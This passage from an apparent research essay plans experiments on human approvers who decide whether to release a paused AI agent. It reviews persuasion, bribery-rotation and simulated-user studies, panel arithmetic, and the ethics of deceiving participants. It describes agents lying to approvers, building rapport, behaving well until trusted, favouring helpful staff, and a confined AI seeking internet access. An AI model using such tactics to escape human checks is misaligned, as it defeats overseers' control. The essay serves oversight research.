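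The adviser established a track record over the first four conversations. A helpful adviser was right every time, a mixed one half the time and an unhelpful one never. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. The language models had access to the earlier conversations, and the researchers had instructed them to build rapport.

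| Experiment and adviser | Participants learned the right answers as they went | Switched, helpful adviser | Switched, mixed adviser | Switched, unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

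The rates in the first two experiments (123 and 128 students) are so high partly because the last question was one the participant felt unsure about. In the third (420 students), the last question was one the participant had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. The third experiment also assigned feedback at random, so it is the strongest test of feedback's effect.

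The gap between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that people prefer an adviser who misleads them. But when people got no feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not detectably reduce their preference for the model.

Some students in the third experiment got only a one-line hint giving the model's answer. Overall, hints persuaded 17% of students, while conversations persuaded 42%. When students received feedback, a good record made hints more persuasive too, with 25% following a hint from a helpful model and 6% following one from an unhelpful model. The researchers could not show that a record mattered more in conversations than in hints. Students may simply have been learning whether the advice was reliable, without forming any bond with the adviser.

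Trust did not build up much either. In the fourth experiment, 83% of people who disagreed with GPT-5 in their first conversation switched to its answer. After four correct answers the figure was 90%, which is not a significant rise. The first figure is slightly inflated because most of the model's early answers were true. A fairer comparison, which the researchers had not planned, gives a rise from 74% to 90%, but even then most of the trust was there at the start. If approvers behave the same way, a one-session test would catch much of the danger from misplaced trust.

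Across the fourth experiment, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65% of the time. A perfect record also did little to make people agree with human advisers. Jones and colleagues suggest that many of these advisers knew too little to explain even a correct answer well, and that their bad explanations cancelled out the benefit of having been right.

In the first four conversations of the third experiment, students without feedback noticed some of the falsehoods. When they disagreed with the model, they came to accept 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones. Yet those who had resisted a false answer were no warier of the model in the final conversation. Even students who had seen the right answers could not say why an unhelpful model kept getting things wrong, and they rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely. A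 company would want its approvers to know the difference, because it would need to repair a buggy agent but might need to keep a deceptive one switched off.

The researchers also used a language model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. When a model disagreed with someone and flattered them in its opening message, its odds of success were about 2.5 times as high, after allowing for how the person had begun. This is the study's closest evidence of rapport, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so something else may explain the link. GPT-5 was very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of comparable conversations, against 40% for GPT-4.5. Asking people about their own lives had no reliable link with success.

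All of this happened in one sitting, and the conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average. The participants earned nothing for being right, so an approver with a bonus at stake might keep better track of the agent's mistakes.

### A quiz in which people grew warier

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, a quiz study by Liu and colleagues, seems to point the other way. On the first of the ten questions, people agreed with Claude about 13 percentage points more often than with a human persuader. This lead shrank by about one point per question, while agreement with human persuaders stayed flat. The decline occurred mainly when Claude argued for the wrong answer, at about 1.6 points per question. When it argued for the right answer, the decline was 0.45 points per question and could be due to chance. DeepSeek v3 showed the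 same pattern.

If we assume a steady decline, Claude's success with wrong answers fell from about 53% on the first question to 39% on the tenth. In signal detection terms, the quiz-takers' criterion rose from about −0.69 to −0.41, and their d′ from about 1.25 to 1.40. This rough calculation suggests that they mostly became more suspicious of Claude and only slightly better at telling when it was misleading them.

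Catching the model in a falsehood seems to have made people less likely to agree with it. Liu and colleagues looked for moments when someone stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer although Claude had argued against it. Average agreement with Claude fell from 72.6% before such moments to 60.5% after them, while human persuaders saw no such drop. The general decline may explain part of the difference, as may the fact that people who catch one falsehood are probably harder to fool anyway.

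People may also have tired of the models' style. Another language model counted an average of 5.3 repetitive habits of speech per conversation for Claude and 3.1 for humans. Simply believing that the partner was an AI does not seem to explain the decline. About half of the people with a human partner thought it was an AI, and they did not become warier of their partner's wrong answers.

The quiz-takers grew warier and the students in the other study did not, even though the quiz-takers apparently learned the right answers only at the end. One likely reason is that many of the quiz questions were easy. One was whether Neil or Lassie Armstrong was the first person on the moon, and anybody who knows the answer can catch a false argument without help. People answering alone got 70% of the quiz questions right, compared with 49% of the students' puzzles. The best quiz-takers also earned a bonus.

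The two results are also closer than they look. A decline of 1.6 points per question adds up to about 6 points over four conversations. The third experiment by Jones and colleagues could not have detected an effect that small, because the two groups that talked to the model without feedback had about 50 people each, which gives the difference between them a margin of error of about 20 points. Both studies fit the view that people learn slowly from the falsehoods they catch on their own and much faster when someone tells them the right answer.

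An approver who opens the repair ticket can catch the billing agent's lies without help, but one who relies on the conversation will struggle to tell whether they judged it correctly. How much approvers learn over the months may therefore depend on whether they keep checking the tickets.

The persuader can also change over repeated conversations. Across the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, the language models conceded the point in 0.8% of participants' first conversations and 9.0% of their fifth, perhaps because models follow instructions less well as their record of past messages grows. All of these concessions came from GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 made none in 702 conversations. In a study lasting several weeks, an experimenter could mistake such concessions for learning by the approvers.

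### Tired approvers

We can learn little about fatigue from either study. Liu and colleagues' participants finished in about half an hour. People watching a screen for rare signals usually begin to miss more of them at around that point, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Alert fatigue is another problem, familiar in hospitals, where doctors dismiss most of their software's drug warnings, partly because so many are irrelevant.

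Alert fatigue is probably the bigger problem for an approver. If 95 of every 100 pauses are false alarms, someone who approves every request unread is right 95% of the time with less effort. This is more a sensible habit than tiredness, but it fails on the five real alarms. It would look like rapport in the table above, because approvals of both kinds of request would rise. Unlike tiredness, though, it would persist after a week off, and unlike rapport, it would carry over to an unfamiliar agent.

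To measure ordinary tiredness, the experimenter could lengthen sessions to a realistic shift of several hours and give the same illegitimate request to some approvers at the start and to others at the end. If the late group does worse, and the gap closes at the beginning of the next session, tiredness is the likely cause.

### What rotation does to bribery

A company worried about rapport might rotate its approvers. Governments do this with officials who could take bribes, and the German federal government adopted a rotation directive in 1998. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea with a bribery game.

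In each of 30 rounds, a player acting as a firm could offer an official up to 9 talers, the game's currency. If the official accepted, the experimenter tripled the money. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid both players 36 talers, and a favour, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 and cost each of the 16 other participants 3. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose everything.

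An official who has accepted a bribe earns more in that round by keeping it and deciding honestly. The main selfish reason to favour the firm is to encourage it to pay again. In an earlier experiment, the same firm and official played together throughout. Abbink instead paired them at random in each round, so neither knew who the other was.

| | Same partner throughout | New random partner each round |
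|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds in which the official did the favour | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Extra offered after a favour, compared with after an honest decision | 3.43 talers | 1.20 talers |

With rotation, favours fell by two thirds, partly because firms offered less and partly because officials who had received an offer were less likely to grant a favour in return. The comparison isn't fully randomised because the data on fixed pairs come from the earlier sessions, but the software was the same and the instructions differed only in how they described the pairing. The experiment left out the drawbacks of rotation, such as the need for training and officials' unfamiliarity with their cases.

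Later experiments had broadly similar results. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, Bühren (2020) found that officials in both countries were less likely to return a bribe with a favour when they faced strangers. German firms expected this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. The effect was not significant among Chinese firms.

Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Staff-rotation in Public Administration on the Decision to Bribe*, studied officials who had committed themselves to returning bribes, so the results do not reflect officials pocketing the money and doing nothing. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions. Firms kept offering bribes even though officials rarely accepted. There would be even less reason for a language model to stop asking,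 because repeating a request takes almost no effort.

### Whether a chatbot can return a favour

These experiments test reciprocity, in which each side does the other a favor and expects one in return. As in the other bribery games, nobody deceived the officials, so rotation might not help when an approver grants a request because the agent's story sounds true.

A chatbot cannot hand over talers, but it may be able to do approvers favours. The billing agent could clear an approver's backlog of tickets, praise them in a report to their manager, or spare them a night of correcting invoices by hand. If it remembers who helped it, it can favour those people later, and they may come to expect this. Wiping the agent's memory between requests would prevent it from rewarding people for past help, although an approver could still feel grateful to it.

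Rotation in the bribery games also worked under conditions that a company would struggle to copy. The firms could not recognise the officials they met. The billing agent could probably identify its approvers by name, and most companies have only a few people qualified for the job. If six approvers take turns, each meets the agent again within weeks, and an agent that retains past conversations can resume each relationship where it left off instead of starting again with a stranger.

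### Changing one approver or the whole panel

How a company rotates its panel can matter as much as whether it does. In a hypothetical panel, three approvers must agree, and they err independently. Rapport makes each approver easier to fool, so the agent fools them 20% of the time in their first month, 40% in their second and 60% in their third, after which they leave.

If the company replaces all three together, the panel releases the agent on 0.8% of illegitimate requests in the first month, 6.4% in the second and 21.6% in the third. If it replaces one person each month, the panel always contains a newcomer, someone in their second month and someone in their third. The rate is 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.60, or 4.8%, every month, which is half the 9.6% average for replacing all three together. The difference is larger against an agent that could save its worst request for the third month.

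The same arithmetic applies if approvers learn instead and their rates fall from 60% to 20%. The risky month is then the first, when the whole panel is new, and replacing one person at a time again holds the panel's rate at 4.8%. When each approver has a veto, it helps to have members at different stages of exposure.

This advantage depends on the newcomer judging requests independently. If newcomers approved whatever the two veterans approved, the staggered panel's rate under rapport would be 0.40 × 0.60, or 24%. In this example, the benefit disappears once newcomers defer to the veterans a quarter of the time. A new employee who sees two experienced colleagues approve a request could easily defer more often than that, so newcomers should vote before seeing the others' votes.

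Replacing everyone also loses what the panel has learned. An approver who has twice heard the agent blame a misfiring alarm would recognise the excuse the third time. Accountants have argued for years about a similar problem. The European Union makes listed companies change their audit firm periodically so that auditors do not grow too close to their clients, but critics say a new firm needs time to understand the business and may miss problems in the meantime. A written log of past requests, excuses and refusals would preserve some of the panel's knowledge.

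Rotation has another drawback if some people are more gullible than others. Suppose one employee in ten would believe a certain false story and the other nine never would. A single permanent approver gives the agent a 10% chance of getting out, however often it tries. If the company replaces the approver every month, the agent meets twelve people in a year, and the chance that at least one of them believes the story is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%.

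| Approvers who must agree | Chance of release in a year, same people throughout | Chance of release in a year, all replaced monthly |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 72% |
| Two | 1% | 11% |
| Three | 0.1% | 1.2% |

Vetoes and rotation therefore work better together than rotation does alone. But the figures for panels hold only if gullible employees are scattered at random. The risk will be higher if the company picks panels from one department whose members tend to believe the same stories. The company could remove much of the problem by sending any later version of a refused request back to the same approvers, or at least attaching their refusal and reasons to it.

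### An experiment over four weeks

To separate the effects of rapport from those of experience in general, an experimenter could begin with lone approvers, who are much easier to schedule than panels. All participants would join at the same time and attend one session a week.

| Group | Weeks 1 to 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Judge requests from the same agent every week | Judge requests from that agent |
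| Rotating | Judge requests from a different agent each week | Judge requests from an unfamiliar agent |
| Newcomers | Do unrelated paid work | Judge requests from an unfamiliar agent |

All the agents would run on the same model under different names. In week 4, the fixed and rotating groups would have equal job experience, so any difference between them would come from the history between approver and agent. A difference between the rotating group and the newcomers would show the effect of three weeks of approving, whether from learning the agents' tricks or from alert fatigue. Ordinary staff rotation mixes these effects because it replaces an experienced approver with an inexperienced one.

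Newcomers need the unrelated work because some people will drop out. If newcomers joined only in week 4, they would include the kind of impatient people who had already left the other groups.

In half of the fixed and rotating groups, the agents would keep their memory from week to week. In the other half, the experimenter would wipe it after each session. An agent that kept its memory could use what it had learned about its approver in the fixed group, or reuse arguments that had worked on other people in the rotating group. If fixed approvers became more lenient even towards an agent that had no memory of them, the cause would lie in the approvers. Short notes would be a sensible way to store the memory, because full transcripts may make the model more likely to concede.

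Each session would contain four requests. Half of the approvers in the fixed and rotating groups would get two illegitimate requests every week. The other half would get only legitimate requests for three weeks, then their first two illegitimate ones in week 4. This imitates an agent that behaves well until people trust it. If these approvers granted more of the illegitimate requests in week 4 than those who had received some earlier, an agent would gain an advantage by waiting, which no single session could reveal. Each illegitimate request should appear early for some approvers and late for others, so that differences in difficulty between requests are not mistaken for changes in the approvers.

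By the formula given earlier, detecting a rise in wrongful releases from 40% to 55% takes about 170 decisions per group. If each approver gets two illegitimate requests in week 4 and the intraclass correlation is 0.2, each group needs 102 people. If a tenth of the participants leave after each session, each group has to start with 140. That is enough to compare the fixed and rotating groups as a whole, but not to determine reliably whether memory matters more in one than in the other.

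The experimenter could then build simulated panels from people who have served for different lengths of time. Only real panels can show whether newcomers defer to veterans, so a smaller follow-up should put one newcomer on a panel with two people who have served for three weeks.

One more group should get a weekly audit report listing the previous week's wrong decisions. The other groups would get no feedback until the end. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback was associated with a fall from 48% to 21% in the success rate of a consistently wrong model. Adding a second approver who erred independently would reduce the rate from 48% to 23%. Few agents will be wrong every time, so an audit would probably help a real company less, but it might still cost less than another person on night duty.

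## Piloting with simulated approvers

Before recruiting anyone, an experimenter can run a pilot in which language models play the approvers. Each simulated approver gets the rules, the ticket and the logs, talks to the persuader, and answers yes or no. For a few hundred dollars, the experimenter can find broken requests, such as a badly worded repair ticket, and compare many versions of the experiment before paying for a four-week study that starts with 140 people in each group. The pilot is much less reliable for predicting what people will do.

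### Finding broken requests

Suppose the ticket lists "customer records" and the agent requests the customer database. Some approvers will treat these as the same thing and others won't, so the request has no clear right answer. The people who wrote the request may never notice the ambiguity, because they know what they meant.

In *UnexpectedParrots*, Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) built a tool that looks for this kind of flaw. It generates 50 simulated participants with varied backgrounds, has a language model answer the study's questions as each of them, and records the reasoning the model writes before each answer. A second model then searches that reasoning for questions that participants understood differently. In one example, a survey asked how often people had come across AI-generated content in the past month. One simulated participant chose "not sure" because they were unfamiliar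 with AI, and another chose "often" because they considered themselves good at spotting it. Both had answered based on their ability to detect AI content instead of how often they had come across it.

This works even if the simulated participants don't resemble real people, because a question with several incompatible readings needs rewriting no matter who finds them. The tool produced more new and better criticisms than small human pilots did, for a similar or smaller budget. It also produces many criticisms to sort through, including 71 of the questions in the example survey alone.

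For release requests, the experimenter could ask each simulated approver which line of the ticket decided its answer. A request probably needs work if the approvers name different lines, or if a strong model gets it wrong with the complete file and no persuader.

### Ranking requests by difficulty

It would also help to know in advance how many people each request will fool, but simulated approvers seem to be poor at predicting this. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in Britain read Reddit comments on three topics, such as universal basic income, and rank the comments by how convincing they were. Six language models then played each participant in turn, and none of them ranked the comments as people had. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of 1,035 conversations between people and AI,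 models' predictions of how far each person's belief would shift had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual shifts, which means they accounted for 9% to 25% of the variation.

Models might predict difficulty better on release requests, where the ticket contains the right answer. Until someone shows that they do, piloting with a few dozen people is a safer way to estimate it.

Those people could also improve the simulation. The models in the study by Pohl and colleagues could not infer participants' initial opinions from traits such as age and personality. When the researchers supplied the real initial opinions, five of the six models showed no consistent bias in one direction, although they often misjudged individuals. An experimenter could therefore collect first votes from real people and use each vote as the starting position of a simulated approver.

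### A simulation with a human counterpart

Wachowiak and colleagues tested their dishonest assistants and their warden, a second model that privately warns the user, on both simulated users and people. The simulations covered 14 scenarios and 16,212 interactions. In one scenario, a confined AI asks its safety operator for unrestricted internet access. In another, a lead researcher presses a safety reviewer to approve a model despite three unresolved problems from testing.

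In the main comparison, the strongest model in each of seven families tried to persuade the weakest one over eight turns. The persuaders achieved their hidden goals 34.7% of the time, but 12.3% of the time when a warden advised the target. The warden also lowered honest requesters' success rate by 14.8 percentage points.

The simulations tested questions that would have been expensive to test on people. A warden no stronger than the model it protected cut the success rate to 13.5%, nearly as low as the 10.8% achieved with a warden as strong as the persuader. Wardens that explained their suspicions reduced the rate by 23 percentage points more than wardens that could only display a risk warning. The simulations cost $1,050 in total, about a third of which went on preliminary and extra runs. Each main interaction cost about four cents. At that price, an experimenter could try six persuader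 settings on 20 matched pairs of release requests, with ten simulated approvers for each version, for about $100. Running the same 2,400 conversations with people would take 600 hours at 15 minutes each.

The dishonest assistant succeeded 65.4% of the time with people, compared with 34.7% with simulated approvers. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because people saw four scenarios instead of 14 and faced only one persuader, Gemini 3 Flash. But the gap is large enough to reverse the advice a company would get about using majority votes. If approvers erred independently, a two-out-of-three majority would lower a wrongful release rate of 34.7% to 28%, but raise one of 65.4% to 72%.

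For a fairer comparison, Wachowiak and colleagues reran the four human scenarios with simulated users, keeping the same persuader and warden. The simulated users were still harder to manipulate than people. When there was no warden, their results averaged over several models were close to the human ones in every scenario except the file-access task, which is the one most like the billing agent's case. Simulated users also followed the warden's advice far more closely than people did. No single model predicted people well, because each made much the same decision every time. An experimenter who used copies of one such model to estimate ρ, the correlation between approvers' errors, would conclude that a second approver is useless.

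Other simulations err in the opposite direction. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in a conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and another model classified both that message and the real one. Customers who never bought anything resisted the sale in 25.1% of their real messages but only 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the first model that it could lose interest mostly moved the error to the customers who did buy.

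*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and likewise found the simulators too cooperative. Simulators also differ by model. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), the main GPT simulator tended to restate its request where real users would have objected, while another GPT model and two Claude models behaved more like people. So no standard correction would turn a simulated release rate into a human one.

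### Following belief from message to message

A simulated approver could reach the same final decision as a person even if its opinion changed very differently during the conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tracked such changes in people by asking them, after every message from GPT-5, how much they agreed with a claim. When they sorted 84 of these records into two groups, 44 people had moved by an average of 4 points out of 100 and 40 people by an average of 44 points. The second group moved early and then partly reversed. If approvers do the same, a company is more exposed to persuasion when its software accepts approval at any moment than when it takes votes at the end.

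The researchers then built three simulated listeners. The first was an ordinary language model, and the second was a language model given a map of related beliefs. The third stored its beliefs as probabilities in a Bayesian network, in which a change in one belief affects the others. For each message to this third listener, a language model split the message into separate arguments, a fixed formula updated the probabilities, and a language model wrote the reply.

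Moore and colleagues tested their simulated listeners with a persuader that only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. The ordinary language model moved about 8 points further in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. On a claim about internet censorship, it moved 89 points for the repetition and less than one point for GPT-5. The Bayesian listener moved less for repetition than for arguments. People presumably would too, but the human participants only faced GPT-5.

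Of six persuaders, the repetitive one ranked second with the ordinary model, first with the model that had the map, and last with the Bayesian listener. An experimenter who used ordinary simulated approvers to pick a persuader might therefore choose one that merely bores people, and then credit the panel with resisting it.

The Bayesian listener is only a partial solution. It scored 81 out of 100 for human likeness, against 80 for real people and about 64 for the other two listeners, but another language model did the scoring. When the researchers compared the listeners with people who had started from similar beliefs, the Bayesian one was barely more accurate than the others. It also needs a separate network for each claim, which would be a lot of work for 20 pairs of release requests.

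### Simulated panels

Language models also agree with each other too readily, which is a problem when simulating a panel. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) replayed 100 real group discussions of a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each simulated member started with a real participant's answer. Of the 45 groups in which every human had spoken, 51.1% ended in full agreement. Simulations of those groups did so 85.2% of the time with a DeepSeek model in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode.

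When Shao disguised the puzzle so that the model would not recognise it, 74% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer. Agreement did not always come from discussion either. When members could not see each other's messages, full agreement fell from 87% to 31% in chat mode, but only from 100% to 91% in reasoning mode. A pilot with such panels would contain very few lone objectors, who are the reason for giving each approver a veto.

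*SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested committees of language models that voted without discussion. Eight locally run models rated existing answers to 120 user requests, and a high enough rating counted as approval. Human raters had put 72 of the answers below the standard. Single models approved between 19 and 67 of these poor answers, while seven-member committees deciding by majority approved between 42 and 50. But the median number approved was 44 or 45 at every committee size.

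The narrower range is less impressive than it looks, because any two seven-member committees drawn from eight models share six members. A larger committee mainly protected against picking an unusually bad model, but it also removed the chance of picking an unusually good one. As for the median, five of the eight models approved more than half of the poor answers on their own, and majority voting cannot be expected to correct errors that most members make. If seven models each approved 62% of the poor answers independently, a majority would approve about 54 of the 72. The real committees approved fewer, as they would if the models shared errors, but the models also differed widely in strictness. Sun and colleagues note that their results do not separate shared errors from high individual error rates.

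Giving a second model a veto can make little difference. The strictest model, Qwen3.5 9B, approved 19 poor answers. Adding a veto from Gemma 4 E4B reduced this to 17, but only because Gemma returned no usable score for the other two. Gemma may have missed the same kinds of flaws as Qwen, or it may have been lenient in general.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured shared errors separately, using 174,384 votes by 28 models on tasks such as checking code and verifying facts. Repeated runs of the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, so three copies of one model would vote almost like a single approver. For openly available models from different families, the average was about 0.6. These correlations are between the impressions assumed to lie behind the votes, so they must be converted to ρ. For approvers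 who each err 40% of the time, 0.6 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.4, and a second approver with a veto would reduce wrongful releases to 26%.

Discussion does not necessarily remove shared errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026), teams of models made rough numerical estimates. Debate eliminated 93% of the disagreement within teams but only about 1% of the error their members shared.

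None of this gives a value of ρ for people. The models in Sun and colleagues' committees faced no persuader, and nobody had written the answers to deceive them. Language models also learn from much the same text, whereas a database engineer and a customer service manager know different things. But two people on the same night shift may both be tired, which a simulation would miss.

### What a pilot can establish

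An experimenter may use a simulated pilot to decide what to test, but not to estimate how people will behave. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) similarly consider simulations suitable for finding design problems, suggesting the direction of an effect and choosing among designs, but not for confirming a hypothesis without human data.

Even the direction of a simulated effect needs careful interpretation. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 earlier studies. In it, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If both figures held for the same model, a significant simulated result would be almost no evidence that the effect exists in people.

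| Result of the pilot | What the experimenter can do | What only people can show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated approvers interpret the ticket differently | Rewrite the ticket | Whether the new wording is clear |
| The persuader refuses or concedes | Change the model or its instructions | Whether the new version is persuasive |
| One request fools every simulated approver | Check it for mistakes | How many people it fools |
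| One persuader does best against several kinds of simulated approver | Try it on people first | Whether it is the strongest |
| Simulated panels release the agent less often than lone approvers | Check that the software and analysis work | Whether a second approver helps, and by how much |

The second row is the safest because refusals come from the persuader itself, although real approvers may provoke refusals that simulated ones don't. The last row is the most tempting to misuse. Simulations tend to exaggerate effects and understate how much people vary, so sample sizes based on them will usually be too small.

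Researchers can include simulated answers in the final analysis if people judge some of the same requests. They can then measure how far the model's answers differ from the human ones and correct for the difference. Hullman and colleagues explain that this gives valid estimates under stated assumptions, but that it does little to reduce the number of human answers needed when the model predicts people badly. The reduction may be small for panels, because simulated groups agree so readily.

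A small pilot with people should therefore follow the simulated one. Wachowiak and colleagues used 23 participants to check that their scenarios were easy to understand and to fix technical faults. For a panel experiment, this pilot should include some real panels, because about a fifth of the people in the discussions Shao replayed never posted a message, while the simulated members almost always did.

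## Deceiving participants: consent, harm and debriefing

Human approvers, unlike simulated ones, have to agree to take part, and what they learn when they agree may change how they judge. If the experimenter warns them on the consent form that a model will try to manipulate them, they may be more guarded than the employee who deals with the billing agent at night. But if the experimenter mentions only "workplace decisions", they have not agreed to be manipulated.

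The conflict is milder here than in most persuasion research, because a real approver already has some reason to be suspicious. An alarm has paused the agent, and the agent is clearly trying to resume. A participant who knows this is in roughly the same position as a real approver.

A warning also distorts the measured approval rates more than the difference between one approver and two. Suppose it makes every approver stricter by 0.3 standard deviations and leaves d′ unchanged. A lone approver would then grant 29% of illegitimate requests instead of 40%, and 77% of legitimate ones instead of 85%. Two independent approvers with vetoes would grant 8% of illegitimate requests instead of 16%. The second approver's benefit would shrink only from 24 percentage points to 21. But the second approver would block 71% of the illegitimate requests that a lone approver would grant, up from 60%, so a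 heavy warning could make the panel look slightly more effective than it is.

### Which deceptions the test needs

| Possible deception | Needed? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding that the persuader is an AI | No | Say that it is an AI or, if some approvers face a human, that it could be either |
| Hiding that the persuader wants approval | No | Say so |
| Pretending that a real company is at risk | No | Say that the company is invented, and use real bonuses and repairs |
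| Inventing other panel members or their votes | No | Recruit real ones |
| Letting the persuader lie | Yes | Say beforehand that it may |
| Not revealing which requests are illegitimate | Yes | Say that some are, and reveal which at the end |

Hiding the persuader's identity would probably achieve little. Hedrih, in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, describes an experiment in which Laura König and colleagues gave German adults a short text on nutrition. Half of the texts carried a note that ChatGPT had written them, and readers rated these about as highly as the unlabelled ones. However, only about 42% of those who got the note reported that the text had named a source, which weakens the result. The nutrition text also wasn't meant to get a particular answer from the reader, as a persuader's messages would be.

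A persuader can also be effective without a hidden goal. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, it had shifted answers to a yes-or-no question on the policy by 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 21. The open conversation was also far more concentrated, so the experiment does not show the effect of secrecy alone. But approvers who know the agent's goal can evidently still provide a fair test of its arguments.

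Giving each participant an invented colleague is the most tempting deception because it would halve the recruiting. A comparison that needs 240 two-person panels takes 480 people, or 240 if a script plays the second member of each panel. But the agent cannot fool a script, so the experiment could not serve its main purpose of measuring correlated failure.

The persuader may still lie about what a real colleague said. The debriefing has to correct this promptly, or an approver could go home believing that another participant had mocked them or broken a promise.

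### What the rules allow

The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception only if the study's value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain any deception as early as they can, preferably when the participant finishes and at the latest when data collection ends, and must let participants withdraw their data. The code rules out invented colleagues and fake stakes here because honest substitutes exist.

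The APA is revising the code, and *Ethics Committee Presents*, its list of sessions for the August convention, still refers to a draft. A December 2024 version keeps much the same limits on deception. Under it, researchers who study a group or community would also seek permission from its leaders.

In the United States, the Common Rule governs most federally funded research on people. A review board may let researchers omit or change parts of the consent process if the risk is minimal, the study could not practicably be done otherwise, and the change does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers give participants the missing information afterwards. Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people face in daily life or in routine examinations.

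The Common Rule also exempts some brief, harmless experiments on adults. An experiment that misleads people about its nature or purpose qualifies only if they have agreed in advance to be unaware or misled. The researchers must also have no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. A release test may well fail that condition, since some people will feel foolish afterwards. Four weekly sessions are also hard to call brief, so planning for an ordinary review would be prudent.

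Most experimental economists are stricter and do not lie to participants at all, mainly for a practical reason. People who suspect that experimenters lie stop believing what they are told about pay, so the pay no longer influences them as intended. This also harms every other researcher who recruits from the same pool.

Economists generally object more to false statements by the experimenter than to omissions, and they let participants deceive each other. The billing agent is hard to classify because it acts like another player but follows instructions the experimenter wrote. Telling approvers plainly that the agent may lie seems to meet the objection, since everything the experimenter tells them is then true.

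### The Reddit experiment

A team linked to the University of Zurich ran a persuasion experiment without the consent of the participants or their community. From November 2024 to March 2025, the team used AI accounts to argue with members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers counted how often members awarded a "delta", the forum's mark for a comment that changed or seriously challenged their view.

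The forum's moderators told members in a post that some accounts had claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The researchers used a separate model to guess members' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts, so that the comments could appeal to them. In their prompt for that model, they falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and donated their data (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

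A university ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024. The university told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow it.

The researchers told the moderators that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes their reply to the moderators, in which they wrote that the potential benefits of the research "substantially outweigh its risks".

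The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. A university ethics commission replied that the risks were minimal and the insights important, so suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It also said that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced "formal legal demands". The university then said that the researchers had decided not to publish, and that its committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

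The researchers eventually apologised in full, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The university told Swissinfo that the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards. It is unclear how this explanation fits with the formal warning.

The claim that disclosure would have ruined the study is somewhat plausible, since members would surely have reacted differently to comments marked as an AI's. But it does not explain why the team never asked the moderators, who said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first.

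Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, sets out a stricter test in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025). Researchers may proceed without consent only if the risks are those of daily life, no other method would answer the question, and the knowledge seems worth it. They must then tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them remove their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, and she thought the fake trauma therapist probably made the study more than low-risk.

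A release experiment fails the second part of her test because researchers have another method. They can ask volunteers to agree to hear from an agent that may lie, without telling them which of its requests are illegitimate.

### Four ways to ask for consent

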